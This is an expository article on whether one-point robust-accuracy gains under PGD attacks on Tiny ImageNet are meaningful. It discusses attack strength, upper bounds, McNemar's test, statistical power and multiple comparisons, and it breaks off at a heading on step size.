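# Small robust-accuracy gains under PGD attacks on Tiny ImageNet: sampling noise, attack strength and the meaning of one percentage point

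## How robust accuracy is measured on Tiny ImageNet

An image classifier that labels most photographs correctly can still fail when someone alters a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered images. To support a new form of it, researchers usually attack their own model and a baseline in the same way and report in a table how many test images each still classifies correctly. A model's clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack.

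*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reports a typical small gain in robust accuracy. The paper changes the loss function that adversarial training minimises and tests the change on several datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs. Under PGD-20, an attack that adjusts each image in 20 steps, the baseline model classified 21.67% of the test images correctly, and the model trained with the new loss classified 22.75% correctly. The gain is 1.08 percentage points, or 108 images in a test set of 10,000.

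Whether 108 images are evidence of a more robust method depends on which images they are, which alterations the attacker may make, and how thoroughly the attack searches them.

### The dataset

Tiny ImageNet began as coursework at Stanford, where CS231n's *Course Project* page offered it as a fallback for students who had no project idea of their own. They would train a classifier, submit its predictions on a test set to the course's evaluation server, and see their place on a class leaderboard. *Tiny ImageNet Challenge*, by Boin, one of those students, describes a dataset of 100,000 training images (500 for each of 200 classes), 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 64 pixels square. Olympus' *Tiny ImageNet*, a documentation page for a machine-learning library, repeats the organisers' description and gives matching figures, with 50 validation and 50 test images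 per class. Most importantly here, it adds that the organisers released the test set without labels.

Researchers can measure ordinary accuracy on a test set with hidden labels, as long as a server scores their predictions. But the standard attack needs each image's correct label in order to push the model away from it, so a researcher who has only the images cannot run the attack properly or score it. In practice, researchers test on the 10,000 labelled validation images instead, and sometimes also use them to choose which saved model to report. The Olympus library has a built-in split of this kind, with 90,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images. These add up to the 110,000 labelled images, so the library evidently holds back a tenth of the training images for validation and tests on the official validation set.

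The 200 classes also help explain why the scores are so low. Random guessing is right 0.5% of the time, and the 64×64-pixel images contain little detail. A robust accuracy near 22% is ordinary on this dataset.

### The threat model

No classifier withstands every change to an image, since a large enough change turns a picture of a goldfish into a picture of a bus. A claim of robustness therefore needs a threat model, which is a statement of the changes the claim covers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the threat model its usual form, in which each image has a set of allowed perturbations and the model must classify the image correctly under the worst of them.

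Most work on Tiny ImageNet defines the set as a box around the original image. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Each number is a brightness level from 0 to 255, which software usually rescales to between 0 and 1. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any of these numbers. You and Lee use the common value of 8/255, so the attacker may change all 12,288 numbers at once, each independently and by up to eight brightness levels in either direction.

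For a model $f$ and $n$ test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, true robust accuracy is then

$$R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y_i\ \text{for every}\ x'\ \text{with}\ \|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\}.$$

The expression $\|x'-x_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single number, and the bold 1 equals one when the condition in the braces holds and zero otherwise. An image counts toward the sum only if the model is right at every point of the box, so a single wrong answer, however rare or hard to find, excludes the image.

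*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy example to show how much robust accuracy can differ from ordinary, or clean, accuracy. In the example, points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label flips between two classes at intervals of length ε. A classifier that has learned the pattern perfectly has 100% clean accuracy but zero robust accuracy, because every point lies within ε of a flip. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is more robust by this standard, with 50% accuracy on both measures.

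Zhang and colleagues also split robust error, the complement of robust accuracy, into two parts. The first covers images that the model misclassifies without an attack, and the second covers images that it classifies correctly but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an allowed change to move them across. In You and Lee's result, the baseline had a clean accuracy of 43.15%, and the attack lowered it by 21.48 points. With the new loss, clean accuracy fell to 41.00%, but the attack lowered it by only 18.25 points. The reported gain of 1.08 points is therefore the 3.23-point reduction in the attack's effect minus the 2.15-point drop in clean accuracy. PGD-20 accuracy alone would not distinguish this from other ways a model can gain a point of robust accuracy.

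### Projected gradient descent

The box contains too many images to check one by one. Even if the attacker keeps to whole brightness levels, each of the 12,288 numbers can take 17 values (the original, eight above it and eight below), which makes more than $10^{15{,}000}$ images around a single photograph. Researchers instead search the box, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD).

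PGD uses the model's own loss, a number that grows as the model becomes less confident in the correct label. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each of the 12,288 numbers, whether raising it or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack moves every number a fixed distance α in the harmful direction, and then pulls back any number that has left the box. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, writes the rule as

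$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal{B}_\infty(x^0,\varepsilon)}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^t),y)\right)\right).$$

Here $x^0$ is the original image, $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, and $f_\theta(x^t)$ is the output of a model with parameters θ. The projection Π moves the altered image back into the box of half-width ε around the original if a step takes it outside.

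One number from one pixel is enough to show a step. Suppose the red value of some pixel is 100/255 in the original photograph. With ε = 8/255 it may lie anywhere from 92/255 to 108/255. Suppose too that after a few steps the attack has brought it to 107/255, and that the gradient at this point is positive, so that more red would raise the loss. With You and Lee's step size of α = 2/255, the update takes the value to 109/255. That is nine levels from the original, one more than the budget allows, and the projection sets it back to 108/255. Had the gradient been negative, the value would have dropped to 105/255 and the projection would have left it alone. The size of the gradient plays no part. Because the rule keeps only the sign, a faint slope and a steep one both produce a move of two levels. (A last operation, clipping, keeps the value within the range of a real image, so a red value that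 starts at 252/255 can rise by only three levels.)

The box must stay centred on the original photograph for the projection to keep the total change within the budget. The formula printed in You and Lee centres it on the current altered image. Taken literally, the projection would then never do anything, because a step of two levels cannot leave a box of eight, and twenty steps could move a value 40 levels from where it began. Their text describes the projection as enforcing the budget, so the formula is almost certainly a notation error.

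With these settings, a value takes four steps to move from the original to the edge of its range and eight to cross from one edge to the other. Twenty steps therefore leave room for changes of direction, which are necessary because the gradient changes as the image changes. Most versions of the attack start from a random point inside the box. A further run from a new random point is called a random restart. When an attack uses restarts, an image counts as robust only if every run fails.

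### Reading the columns of a table

The names in published tables abbreviate these settings. PGD-10 and PGD-20 take 10 and 20 steps. PGD-50-10 takes 50 steps from each of 10 random starting points, so it computes 500 gradients per image, compared with 20 for PGD-20. The names omit other settings, such as the step size, the loss and, often, the number of restarts. Durgule's robustness tests use a 20-step PGD with three restarts, while You and Lee describe their PGD-20 only as 20 iterations. Two results labeled "PGD-20" can therefore come from attacks that used different amounts of computation.

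PGD-AT, the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, is the usual baseline. At each training step, it runs PGD against the current model and then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images that PGD found. The method is slow because it must run an attack before every update. On Tiny ImageNet, PGD-AT took You and Lee 11.29 hours, while ordinary training took 2.06 hours.

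Zhang and colleagues' TRADES method adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on the clean image. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's predictions on the clean image and on an altered version of it. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this penalty as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty's weight sets how much clean accuracy the model gives up to make its predictions on the two images more alike.

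AutoAttack (AA) is used to test models, not to train them. It runs a fixed ensemble of four different attacks. Croce and Hein published it in 2020 as a standard test with no settings to tune, and many papers now report its results alongside PGD results.

The table below gives some of You and Lee's results on Tiny ImageNet, in per cent, all for the same 18-layer network. FGSM-PGI is a faster method related to PGD-AT. It trains on one-step attacks, each starting from a perturbation saved in an earlier pass over the data.

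| Training method | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-50-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| TRADES | 46.70 | 21.76 | 21.56 | 21.38 | 16.33 |
| FGSM-PGI | 42.72 | 23.63 | 23.35 | 23.07 | 17.58 |
| PGD-AT | 43.15 | 21.93 | 21.67 | 21.44 | 17.44 |
| PGD-AT with the new loss | 41.00 | 22.94 | 22.75 | 22.61 | 18.38 |

The top row shows why research on adversarial robustness is needed. The ordinary model has the highest clean accuracy of the five by more than 16 percentage points, but under PGD-20 it classifies only one image in 10,000 correctly.

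### Why every attack gives an upper bound

For each of the four adversarially trained models, the figures fall from left to right, although the model stays the same. A model has only one true robust accuracy for a given budget and set of images, so at most one of the four different attack figures in each row can equal it.

The reason lies in the difference between the definition and the test. The definition asks whether the model is right at every point of the box. An attack tries some points and delivers one of them, $A(x_i)$, and what the table reports is

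$$\hat R_A(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x_i))=y_i\}.$$

If the model is right everywhere in the box, it is right at $A(x_i)$, so every image that counts towards $R$ also counts towards $\hat R_A$. Some images may count towards $\hat R_A$ but not $R$, because the model can be right at $A(x_i)$ and wrong at a point the attack never reached. Hence $\hat R_A(f)\ge R(f)$ for any attack that keeps to the budget. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, since anyone can check the altered image, but the image may still not be robust if the attack fails. As Mądry and colleagues conceded at the outset, one can never be certain that an attack has found the worst case.

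"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gave evidence that PGD comes close to finding the highest loss an allowed perturbation can cause. For a handful of images from two smaller datasets, it ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. The paper conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima, though it granted that isolated ones might exist. The Tiny ImageNet figures suggest that this was too hopeful, at least as a guide to measured accuracy. For the PGD-AT model, going from PGD-10 to PGD-50-10, which takes far more computation, lowers accuracy by 0.49 points, as if few adversarial examples were left to find. AutoAttack then lowers it by another 4.00 points. Agreement between repeated runs of one attack is some evidence that the attack has converged, but much weaker evidence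 that other attacks would find nothing more.

For comparisons between methods the consequence is awkward. Call the distance between a measured figure and the truth the slack, $s = \hat R_A - R$. For a new method N and a baseline B,

$$\hat R_A(N)-\hat R_A(B)=\big[R(N)-R(B)\big]+\big[s(N)-s(B)\big].$$

Each method's measured accuracy exceeds its true robust accuracy by a slack of at least zero, but the difference between two methods' slacks can have either sign. The measured gain is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gain. A reported gain of one percentage point could be entirely real, or it could arise with no true gain because PGD misses existing adversarial examples on one percentage point more of the test images for the new method than for the baseline.

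### Four questions about one point

Whether the gain is real on these images is the easiest question to settle. Anyone with the two saved models and the exact attack can count the images each model classifies correctly under attack, which here are 2,275 for the new model and 2,167 for the baseline. These counts can vary slightly between runs, because an attack that starts from a random point may break a borderline image on one run and miss it on the next. The difference of 108 is also a net figure. The new model might have kept all of the baseline's images and added 108, or it might have added 700 and lost 592, and the two accuracy percentages don't show which.

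Whether a gain under PGD-20 survives a stronger attack depends on how much PGD-20 overestimates each model's robust accuracy, and the table shows both outcomes. The new loss leads plain PGD-AT by 1.08 points under PGD-20 and still leads by 0.94 under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI leads PGD-AT by 1.68 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.14, or 14 images, under AutoAttack. It is the most robust of the five models under PGD-20, but not under AutoAttack. You and Lee's gain holds up fairly well in this comparison, though AutoAttack is also a search that can miss adversarial examples, so its figures are upper bounds too.

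Accuracy also varies between training runs. Training starts from random parameters and takes the images in random order, so the same recipe produces a somewhat different model each time, but a row in a table usually describes only one model. Boin's coursework gives an early hint of the size of this variation on Tiny ImageNet, though only for clean accuracy. He trained 11 networks of one design from different starting parameters, with slightly different settings. Their validation accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.37 points, and the best and worst were 1.23 points apart. Someone who trained only those two and presented the better one as a new method could have reported a gain of more than one point. Robust accuracy may vary more or less than this, and results from a small network in a student project aren't enough to tell which.

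Lastly, a claim about a method is a claim about images in general, and the 10,000 test images are a sample. The average of Boin's 11 networks scored 49.02% on the validation images and 44.0% on the hidden test set, a drop he judged too large for statistical fluctuation. He suspected that he had tuned his settings too closely to the validation set, but he called that explanation unconvincing and allowed that the two sets of images might simply differ. Such a drop does less harm to a comparison between models, because if both lose five points, the gap between them stays the same. The greater danger to a one-point gain is that a fresh sample of 10,000 photographs would, by luck, contain a few dozen more that suit one model or the other. Unlike slack, this error shrinks as the number of test images grows, and statistical theory gives its size.

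## Statistical theory: what 10,000 test images can resolve

Sampling error comes from the chance selection of images for a test set. Statisticians can estimate its size from the results on a single sample.

### The error of one accuracy figure

Suppose that a model withstands an attack on a share $p$ of all the images the test set might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of testing language models, treats test questions as random draws from such an unseen pool, and the same assumption works for photographs. Score an image 1 if the model still classifies it correctly after the attack, and 0 otherwise. The score has mean $p$, and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean:

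$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)(0-p)^2=p(1-p).$$

The variances of independent draws add up, so the number of correct images among $n$ has variance $np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $n$ turns it into an accuracy and divides its variance by $n^2$. The square root of the result is the binomial standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a robust accuracy of 22% on 10,000 images, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.22\times0.78/10{,}000}=0.0041$, or 0.41 points. About 95% of samples give a figure within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy, so a reported 22% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.8 points. Halving that interval would take 40,000 images, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of images.

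The binomial formula works in practice, at least for ordinary accuracy. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data of three classification tasks, trained a model each time, and tested it on the examples left out. The spread of the accuracies roughly matched the formula.

The standard error of 0.41 points assumes that the images are independent draws. Miller shows that on reading tests that ask several questions about each passage, where this assumption fails, the correct standard error was up to three times the naive one. The grouping in Tiny ImageNet has a milder effect, in the opposite direction. The validation set holds exactly 50 images of every class, so the class proportions can't vary by chance. For a claim about these 200 classes only, the true standard error is therefore somewhat below 0.41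 points.

### Why the obvious comparison is wrong

A baseline at 22% and a new model at 23% differ by one point. If each had been tested on its own sample of 10,000 images, their sampling errors would be independent and the variances would add, giving the difference a standard error of 0.59 points. The usual test statistic, z, is the difference divided by its standard error, which here is 1.7. This is below the conventional threshold of 1.96, which two equally robust models would exceed, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. You and Lee's gain of 1.08 points, from 21.67% to 22.75%, gives a z of 1.84, which is also below the threshold.

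But both models faced the same images. Some photographs are easy enough that almost any adversarially trained network withstands the attack on them, and many others defeat every network. If a sample happens to contain more easy photographs than usual, both accuracies rise together and the gap between them barely moves. The calculation above counts this shared luck as if it were uncertainty about the gap. In Miller's notation, where $x_A$ and $x_B$ are the two models' expected scores on an image, the correct variance is

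$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}}=\mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}}-\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_A,x_B)}{n},$$

so the more the models agree about which images are hard, the more the unpaired test overstates the error.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, made the same objection to what he called the test for the difference of two proportions, and concluded that researchers should never use it. In his experiments with real learning algorithms, the test raised few false alarms but often missed real differences, as one would expect when two models find the same examples hard. It can also raise too many false alarms. In a simulation where each algorithm found a different half of the data hard, a sample with too many examples from one half helped one algorithm and hurt the other, so the unpaired standard error was too small.

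Comparing error bars by eye makes the same mistake and applies a stricter test. The ±0.8-point intervals around You and Lee's two figures overlap by about half a point, but this doesn't show that the gain is noise, because results on shared images can still differ clearly when their intervals overlap.

### McNemar's test

The remedy is to look at what happened on each image. The previous section imagined that You and Lee's new model had gained 700 images on the baseline and lost 592. With that split, the 10,000 images would fall into four groups:

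| | Baseline correct | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New model correct** | 1,575 | 700 |
| **New model wrong** | 592 | 7,133 |

Only the 1,292 discordant images, which one model classifies correctly under attack and the other gets wrong, provide evidence of a difference between the models. The remaining images provide none, because both models classify 1,575 of them correctly and both get the other 7,133 wrong.

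If the two models were equally robust, each discordant image would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. In $D$ tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails averages zero and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt D$. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, compares the observed difference with this spread. If the new model alone is right on $b$ images and the baseline alone on $c$, then

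$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{\text{net gain in images}}{\sqrt{D}}.$$

In the imagined split, z is 108/√1,292, or 3.0, where the unpaired test gave 1.84. The accuracies are the same in both calculations.

A net gain of exactly one point is 100 images, so z is 100/√D. The table shows how the p-value and the 95% interval for the true gain (last column) change with D. The p-value is the probability that two equally robust models would differ by at least this much.

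| Discordant images | Only new model right | Only baseline right | z | p-value | Interval for the gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 450 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| 2,000 | 1,050 | 950 | 2.2 | 0.025 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| 2,600 | 1,350 | 1,250 | 1.96 | 0.050 | 0.0 to 2.0 |
| 3,488 | 1,794 | 1,694 | 1.7 | 0.09 | −0.2 to 2.2 |

The last row gives the number of discordant images expected if the two models' successes were independent. Its z is 1.7, as before, because the unpaired test amounts to McNemar's test with that value of D assumed. Dietterich's version of the formula first subtracts one image from the net gain because counts are whole numbers. This correction matters only for borderline results. With 2,600 discordant images, it lowers z to 1.94, just below the threshold for significance.

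Even when a gain is clearly significant, its size remains quite uncertain. With 1,000 discordant images and a measured gain of 1 point, the data fit a true gain of 0.4 points about as well as one of 1.6.

### How many images are discordant?

Papers report accuracies but rarely D, so a reader usually cannot run the test. The problem also occurs outside robustness research. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) collected claimed improvements on popular language benchmarks and found that most of the papers reported no significance test. In *evalci*, a paper on a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) had to compare nine language models with the unpaired test because only their overall accuracies were public.

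If both networks are public, anyone can attack them and count D. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) collected more than 80 robust image classifiers in one library, which makes D easy to count for those models. Without the networks, a reader has to estimate D from comparisons of other models.

Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, replaced robust models with better ones and counted the images on which the old model withstood an attack but the new one failed. They attacked each model separately on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. In one replacement, robust error fell from 41.55% to 40.65%, a gain of 18 images. The new model failed on 126 images that the old one had withstood, so it must have withstood 144 on which the old one had failed. D, the number of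 discordant images, was therefore 270, or 13.5% of the test set. The same arithmetic gives between 10.8% and 14.3% for the ten replacements they list. Those ten had the most new failures among the pairs where the newer model was better on both clean and attacked images, so a typical pair may have fewer discordant images.

CIFAR-10 models are right far more often than Tiny ImageNet models, which changes how much they can disagree. It is therefore fairer to carry the figure over as a fraction of the disagreement expected from independent models. At the CIFAR-10 models' error rates, independent models would have been discordant on about 48% of images, and the actual 13.5% is 28% of that. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found a comparable pattern without attacks in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. Across 2,145 pairs of ImageNet classifiers, two models were both right or both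 wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. The discordant share was therefore 15% instead of 38%, or 39% of the share expected under independence.

Unrelated models would have 3,488 discordant images on Tiny ImageNet. Applying the two ratios to that number suggests a D of roughly 1,000 to 1,400, which gives a z between 3.2 and 2.7 for a one-point gain. This is a guess, because neither source tested models as weak as those on Tiny ImageNet, where a larger share of the successes may be borderline. However, both sources compared networks of different designs, while a paper that changes only the loss function usually keeps the design fixed, which should make its two models more alike.

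A net gain of $G$ images is significant as long as D, the number of discordant images, stays below $G^2/3.84$. For a gain of 50 images the limit is about 650, which two separately trained networks could easily exceed. For You and Lee's gain of 108 images it is 3,036, so their gain is significant unless the two networks agree only slightly more than unrelated ones would. From a baseline of 22%, a gain of about 1.3 points is significant whatever D is, because even two models with no successes in common would have too few discordant images to make it insignificant.

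### Power

The test can also miss a real improvement. Its power is the probability that it detects a true gain of a given size. Researchers usually want power of at least 80%, but Card and colleagues found that many experiments on language benchmarks fell well short of that.

A true gain exactly at the threshold of 1.96 standard errors gives a power of only 50%, since bad luck pulls the observed gain below the threshold half the time. To succeed 80% of the time, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher. With $n$ images, the smallest gain that the test detects with 80% power is therefore

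$$\delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\frac{\sqrt D}{n}.$$

On 10,000 images this is about 0.9 points if 1,000 images are discordant and 1.25 points if 2,000 are. A true gain of one point would be significant 88% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second. So Tiny ImageNet's validation set is just about large enough to detect the gains that papers report on it, but too small to detect much smaller ones. If a method truly adds half a point, the test will miss it about two times in three, even with only 1,000 discordant images.

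Test sets of similar size can resolve smaller gains when the models are more accurate, because two models that are usually right can disagree on fewer items. Card and colleagues estimated a detectable difference of 0.67 points for a language task with 9,796 items, on which the best model scored 91.6%. By the formula above, that corresponds to about 550 discordant items.

Low power also exaggerates the gains that reach significance. Suppose a new method truly adds 0.3 points, with 1,000 discordant images. An observed gain must reach 0.62 points to be significant, which happens by chance about one time in six. Every significant gain is then at least twice the true improvement. If researchers publish only the significant results, the published gains will be exaggerated even if every calculation is correct. Card and colleagues warn of this effect, particularly when test sets are small. They also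 warn against treating a significant result as proof that the experiment had enough power, since underpowered experiments sometimes produce significant results too.

### Subsets of 1,000 images

Strong attacks are slow, and researchers sometimes run them on only part of the test set. On 1,000 images, one point is ten images. The standard error of a 22% accuracy rises to 1.3 points, and its 95% interval to about ±2.6. If the discordant share stays the same, McNemar's test loses strength by a factor of √10, or about 3.2:

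| Discordant share | z for a one-point gain, 10,000 images | z for a one-point gain, 1,000 images | Detectable gain at 80% power, 10,000 images | Detectable gain at 80% power, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.9 points | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.25 points | 4.0 points |
| 26% | 1.96 | 0.6 | 1.4 points | 4.5 points |

Even in the most favourable row, a true one-point gain would reach significance on a 1,000-image subset only about 17% of the time. The appearance or disappearance of a one-point lead on such a subset is therefore weak evidence for or against an improvement.

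When Angioni and colleagues tested replacing a model with a newer one on 2,000 images, the newer model led by 0.9 points, or 18 images. With 270 discordant images, that lead gives a z of only 1.1, so on this evidence alone the order of the two models could easily be chance. The same percentages on 10,000 images would have given a z of about 2.5.

A subset can still be useful because it may make it practical to run an attack that finds far more adversarial examples. If two models then differ by five points, 1,000 images are enough to show it. Miller suggests using the power formula beforehand to decide whether a random subsample is large enough to answer the question. Both models should be tested on the same subset, or the advantage of pairing is lost. The subset should also be chosen at random, because if the software lists the validation images class by class, the first 1,000 cover only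 20 of the 200 classes.

### Two networks or two methods

The discussion so far compares two particular trained networks. Dietterich distinguished this question from the question of which learning algorithm is better. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier, puts it in the machine, and wants to know whether that classifier is the best available. A company that sells a mail program with a junk filter wants the best learning algorithm, because the filter will learn afresh from each user's mail. A paper that proposes a new form of adversarial training raises the second question, since anyone who adopts the method will train a new network with it.

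For this second question, a test must account for four sources of variation: the choice of test images, the choice of training images, randomness in the training procedure, and mislabelled examples. McNemar's test allows for the test images and for errors in their labels. It uses only one network from each method, so it cannot measure how much the result would change with another training run. Dietterich therefore advised using it to compare algorithms only when the other sources are believed to be small. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that the clean accuracies of fully trained networks differ between runs mostly because the test set is finite. This offers some support for that belief, but robust accuracy would have to be measured separately.

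Dietterich still recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can run only once. Of the five tests he compared, it was the only one usable in that case with an acceptable false-alarm rate. For algorithms that can run ten times, he preferred his own test, which splits the data in half at random five times and trains on each half in turn. One full PGD-AT run took You and Lee 11.29 hours, so ten runs on half-sized training sets would take about 56 hours per method if training time is proportional to the amount of data. Many laboratories could do this, but the results would describe networks trained on half the usual data.

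A simpler check is to train the baseline twice and run McNemar's test on the two networks. If they differ significantly, a significant gain for the new method is weak evidence that the method improves robustness. This check is equivalent to the null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise.

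Image classifiers are easier to compare than language models in one respect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that the randomness in a language model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. A trained classifier always gives the same output for the same image, so the only comparable noise comes from the attack's random starting points.

McNemar's test also assesses only whether a gain would hold on other images under the same attack, so it cannot reveal whether the gain exists only because PGD-20 missed some adversarial examples. Such a gain can be statistically significant, and a larger test set would make it more so.

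### Many comparisons

At a 5% threshold, an average of one in 20 tests of equally robust models gives a false alarm. Few papers run just one comparison. With ten independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{10}$, or 40%, and with 20 it is 64%. Tests that share a baseline and a set of images are not independent, so the actual chance is usually lower, but still well above 5%.

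The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons and then applies the usual threshold. Whether a one-point gain remains significant again depends on D. With 1,000 discordant images, the gain would still be significant after correcting for 31 comparisons, but with 2,000 it would not be significant after correcting for even two.

Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the first by the number of comparisons $m$, the second by $m-1$, and so on, never letting an adjusted value fall below the one before it. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, so it suits a search through many candidates better than a claim about one of them.

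Chandrahas took the published accuracies of nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions and compared all 36 pairs. In the resulting ranking, three of the eight gaps between neighbours, measuring 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant after Holm's correction. All three had an adjusted p-value of 0.065. The other 33 comparisons had smaller p-values, so Holm's correction multiplied the smallest of the three remaining p-values by three. That p-value was therefore about 0.02 originally, and the gap would have been significant without the correction. Chandrahas notes that the paired test, which the data did not allow, could only have reduced the number of doubtful gaps.

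Reporting several attacks in one table raises the same issue. If a paper claims an improvement whenever its method leads under at least one of four attacks, there are four chances of a false alarm. A claim that the method leads under all four needs no correction if the result for each attack is significant at the 5% level. If that claim is false, the method has no true lead under at least one attack, and the test for that attack has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Choosing the column after seeing the results raises the risk. For instance, FGSM-PGI's lead over PGD-AT looks substantial in You and Lee's PGD-20 column and negligible in their AutoAttack column.

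Unreported comparisons can also inflate a reported gain. A researcher might try ten variants of a loss function, none truly better than the baseline, and report only the best. If any two of the networks differ on 1,000 images, the best variant will beat the baseline by about 0.3 points on average. If they differ on 2,000, the average lead will be about 0.5 points. Readers can correct for this only if they know how many variants were tried, and they seldom do. Reporting the best of many checkpoints from one training run can introduce a similar bias.

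Mania and colleagues calculated how many models can be evaluated on one test set before some of the measured accuracies become misleading. With the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard bound guarantees with 95% probability that 257,397 models all score within one point of their true accuracy. With 10,000 images and a robust accuracy of 22%, the same bound covers three models. The bound is pessimistic because it ignores how similar the models are, and Mania and colleagues improved it about fourfold for ImageNet by accounting for similarity. They also cite an earlier replication by Recht, a co-author, and colleagues, who collected new test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found that the models that led on the old images generally led on the new ones. But those models were often separated by several points of clean accuracy, so their order is much easier to reproduce than a one-point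 lead under attack.

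## Attack experiments: steps, step size and random restarts

A larger test set reduces sampling error, but not the error from adversarial examples that an attack misses. To estimate how many it misses, researchers keep the trained network, the test images, the budget ε and the loss fixed, and change only how thoroughly the attack searches. The loss is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If a more thorough search lowers accuracy, the weaker search missed adversarial examples for at least that share of the test images.

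### Steps

In *ME-Net*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of extra attack steps on Tiny ImageNet. Their defence, also called ME-Net, blanks out random pixels, reconstructs the image from the rest and classifies the reconstruction. The baseline was a 121-layer network trained with PGD-AT, which had a clean accuracy of 45.6%. They attacked both models using PGD with ε = 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. The table gives the robust accuracy, in per cent, of the baseline and the most robust version of ME-Net, which also uses adversarial training.

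| Steps | PGD-AT | ME-Net | ME-Net's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 23.3 | 38.8 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 8.2 |
| 40 | 22.4 | 29.4 | 7.0 |
| 100 | 22.3 | 29.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 | 22.1 | 28.5 | 6.4 |

The first seven steps lower the baseline's accuracy by 22.3 points, the next 13 by 0.9, and the next 980 by 0.3. Most of the drop comes early because a pixel value needs only four steps of 2/255 to reach the edge of its allowed range. As long as the gradient keeps its sign, a few steps move the whole image to a corner of the box, and by then PGD has broken most of the images it can break. Later steps adjust only the values whose gradient has changed sign. They raise the loss a little, which matters only for images already very close to a decision boundary.

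An image that survives all 1,000 steps may be robust everywhere in the box. It may also have adversarial examples that the attack missed, either because the attack settled near a local maximum of the loss or because the gradient did not lead toward them. The accuracy curve is flat in all of these cases, so a plateau shows only that this attack has stopped finding new adversarial examples.

ME-Net shows how misleading a plateau can be. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 53.5% after 100 steps and 52.8% after 1,000, and Yang and colleagues chose 1,000 steps to make sure that the result had converged. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then attacked the same defence on 1,000 images, still using cross-entropy, and reduced its accuracy to 30.1%, more than 20 points below the plateau. ME-Net draws a new random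 mask each time it classifies an image, which makes a single gradient noisy, so Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradient computations at every step. They also used a better rule for the step size.

If going from 20 to 1,000 steps lowers a PGD-AT model's robust accuracy by 0.3 points, the number of steps is unlikely to explain a one-point gap under PGD-20 between two models trained with ordinary adversarial training. It is more likely to matter when the new method changes how informative the gradient is. ME-Net's lead fell by almost half between 7 and 20 steps, because the extra steps lowered ME-Net's accuracy by 8.2 points and the baseline's by only 0.9.

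### Step size

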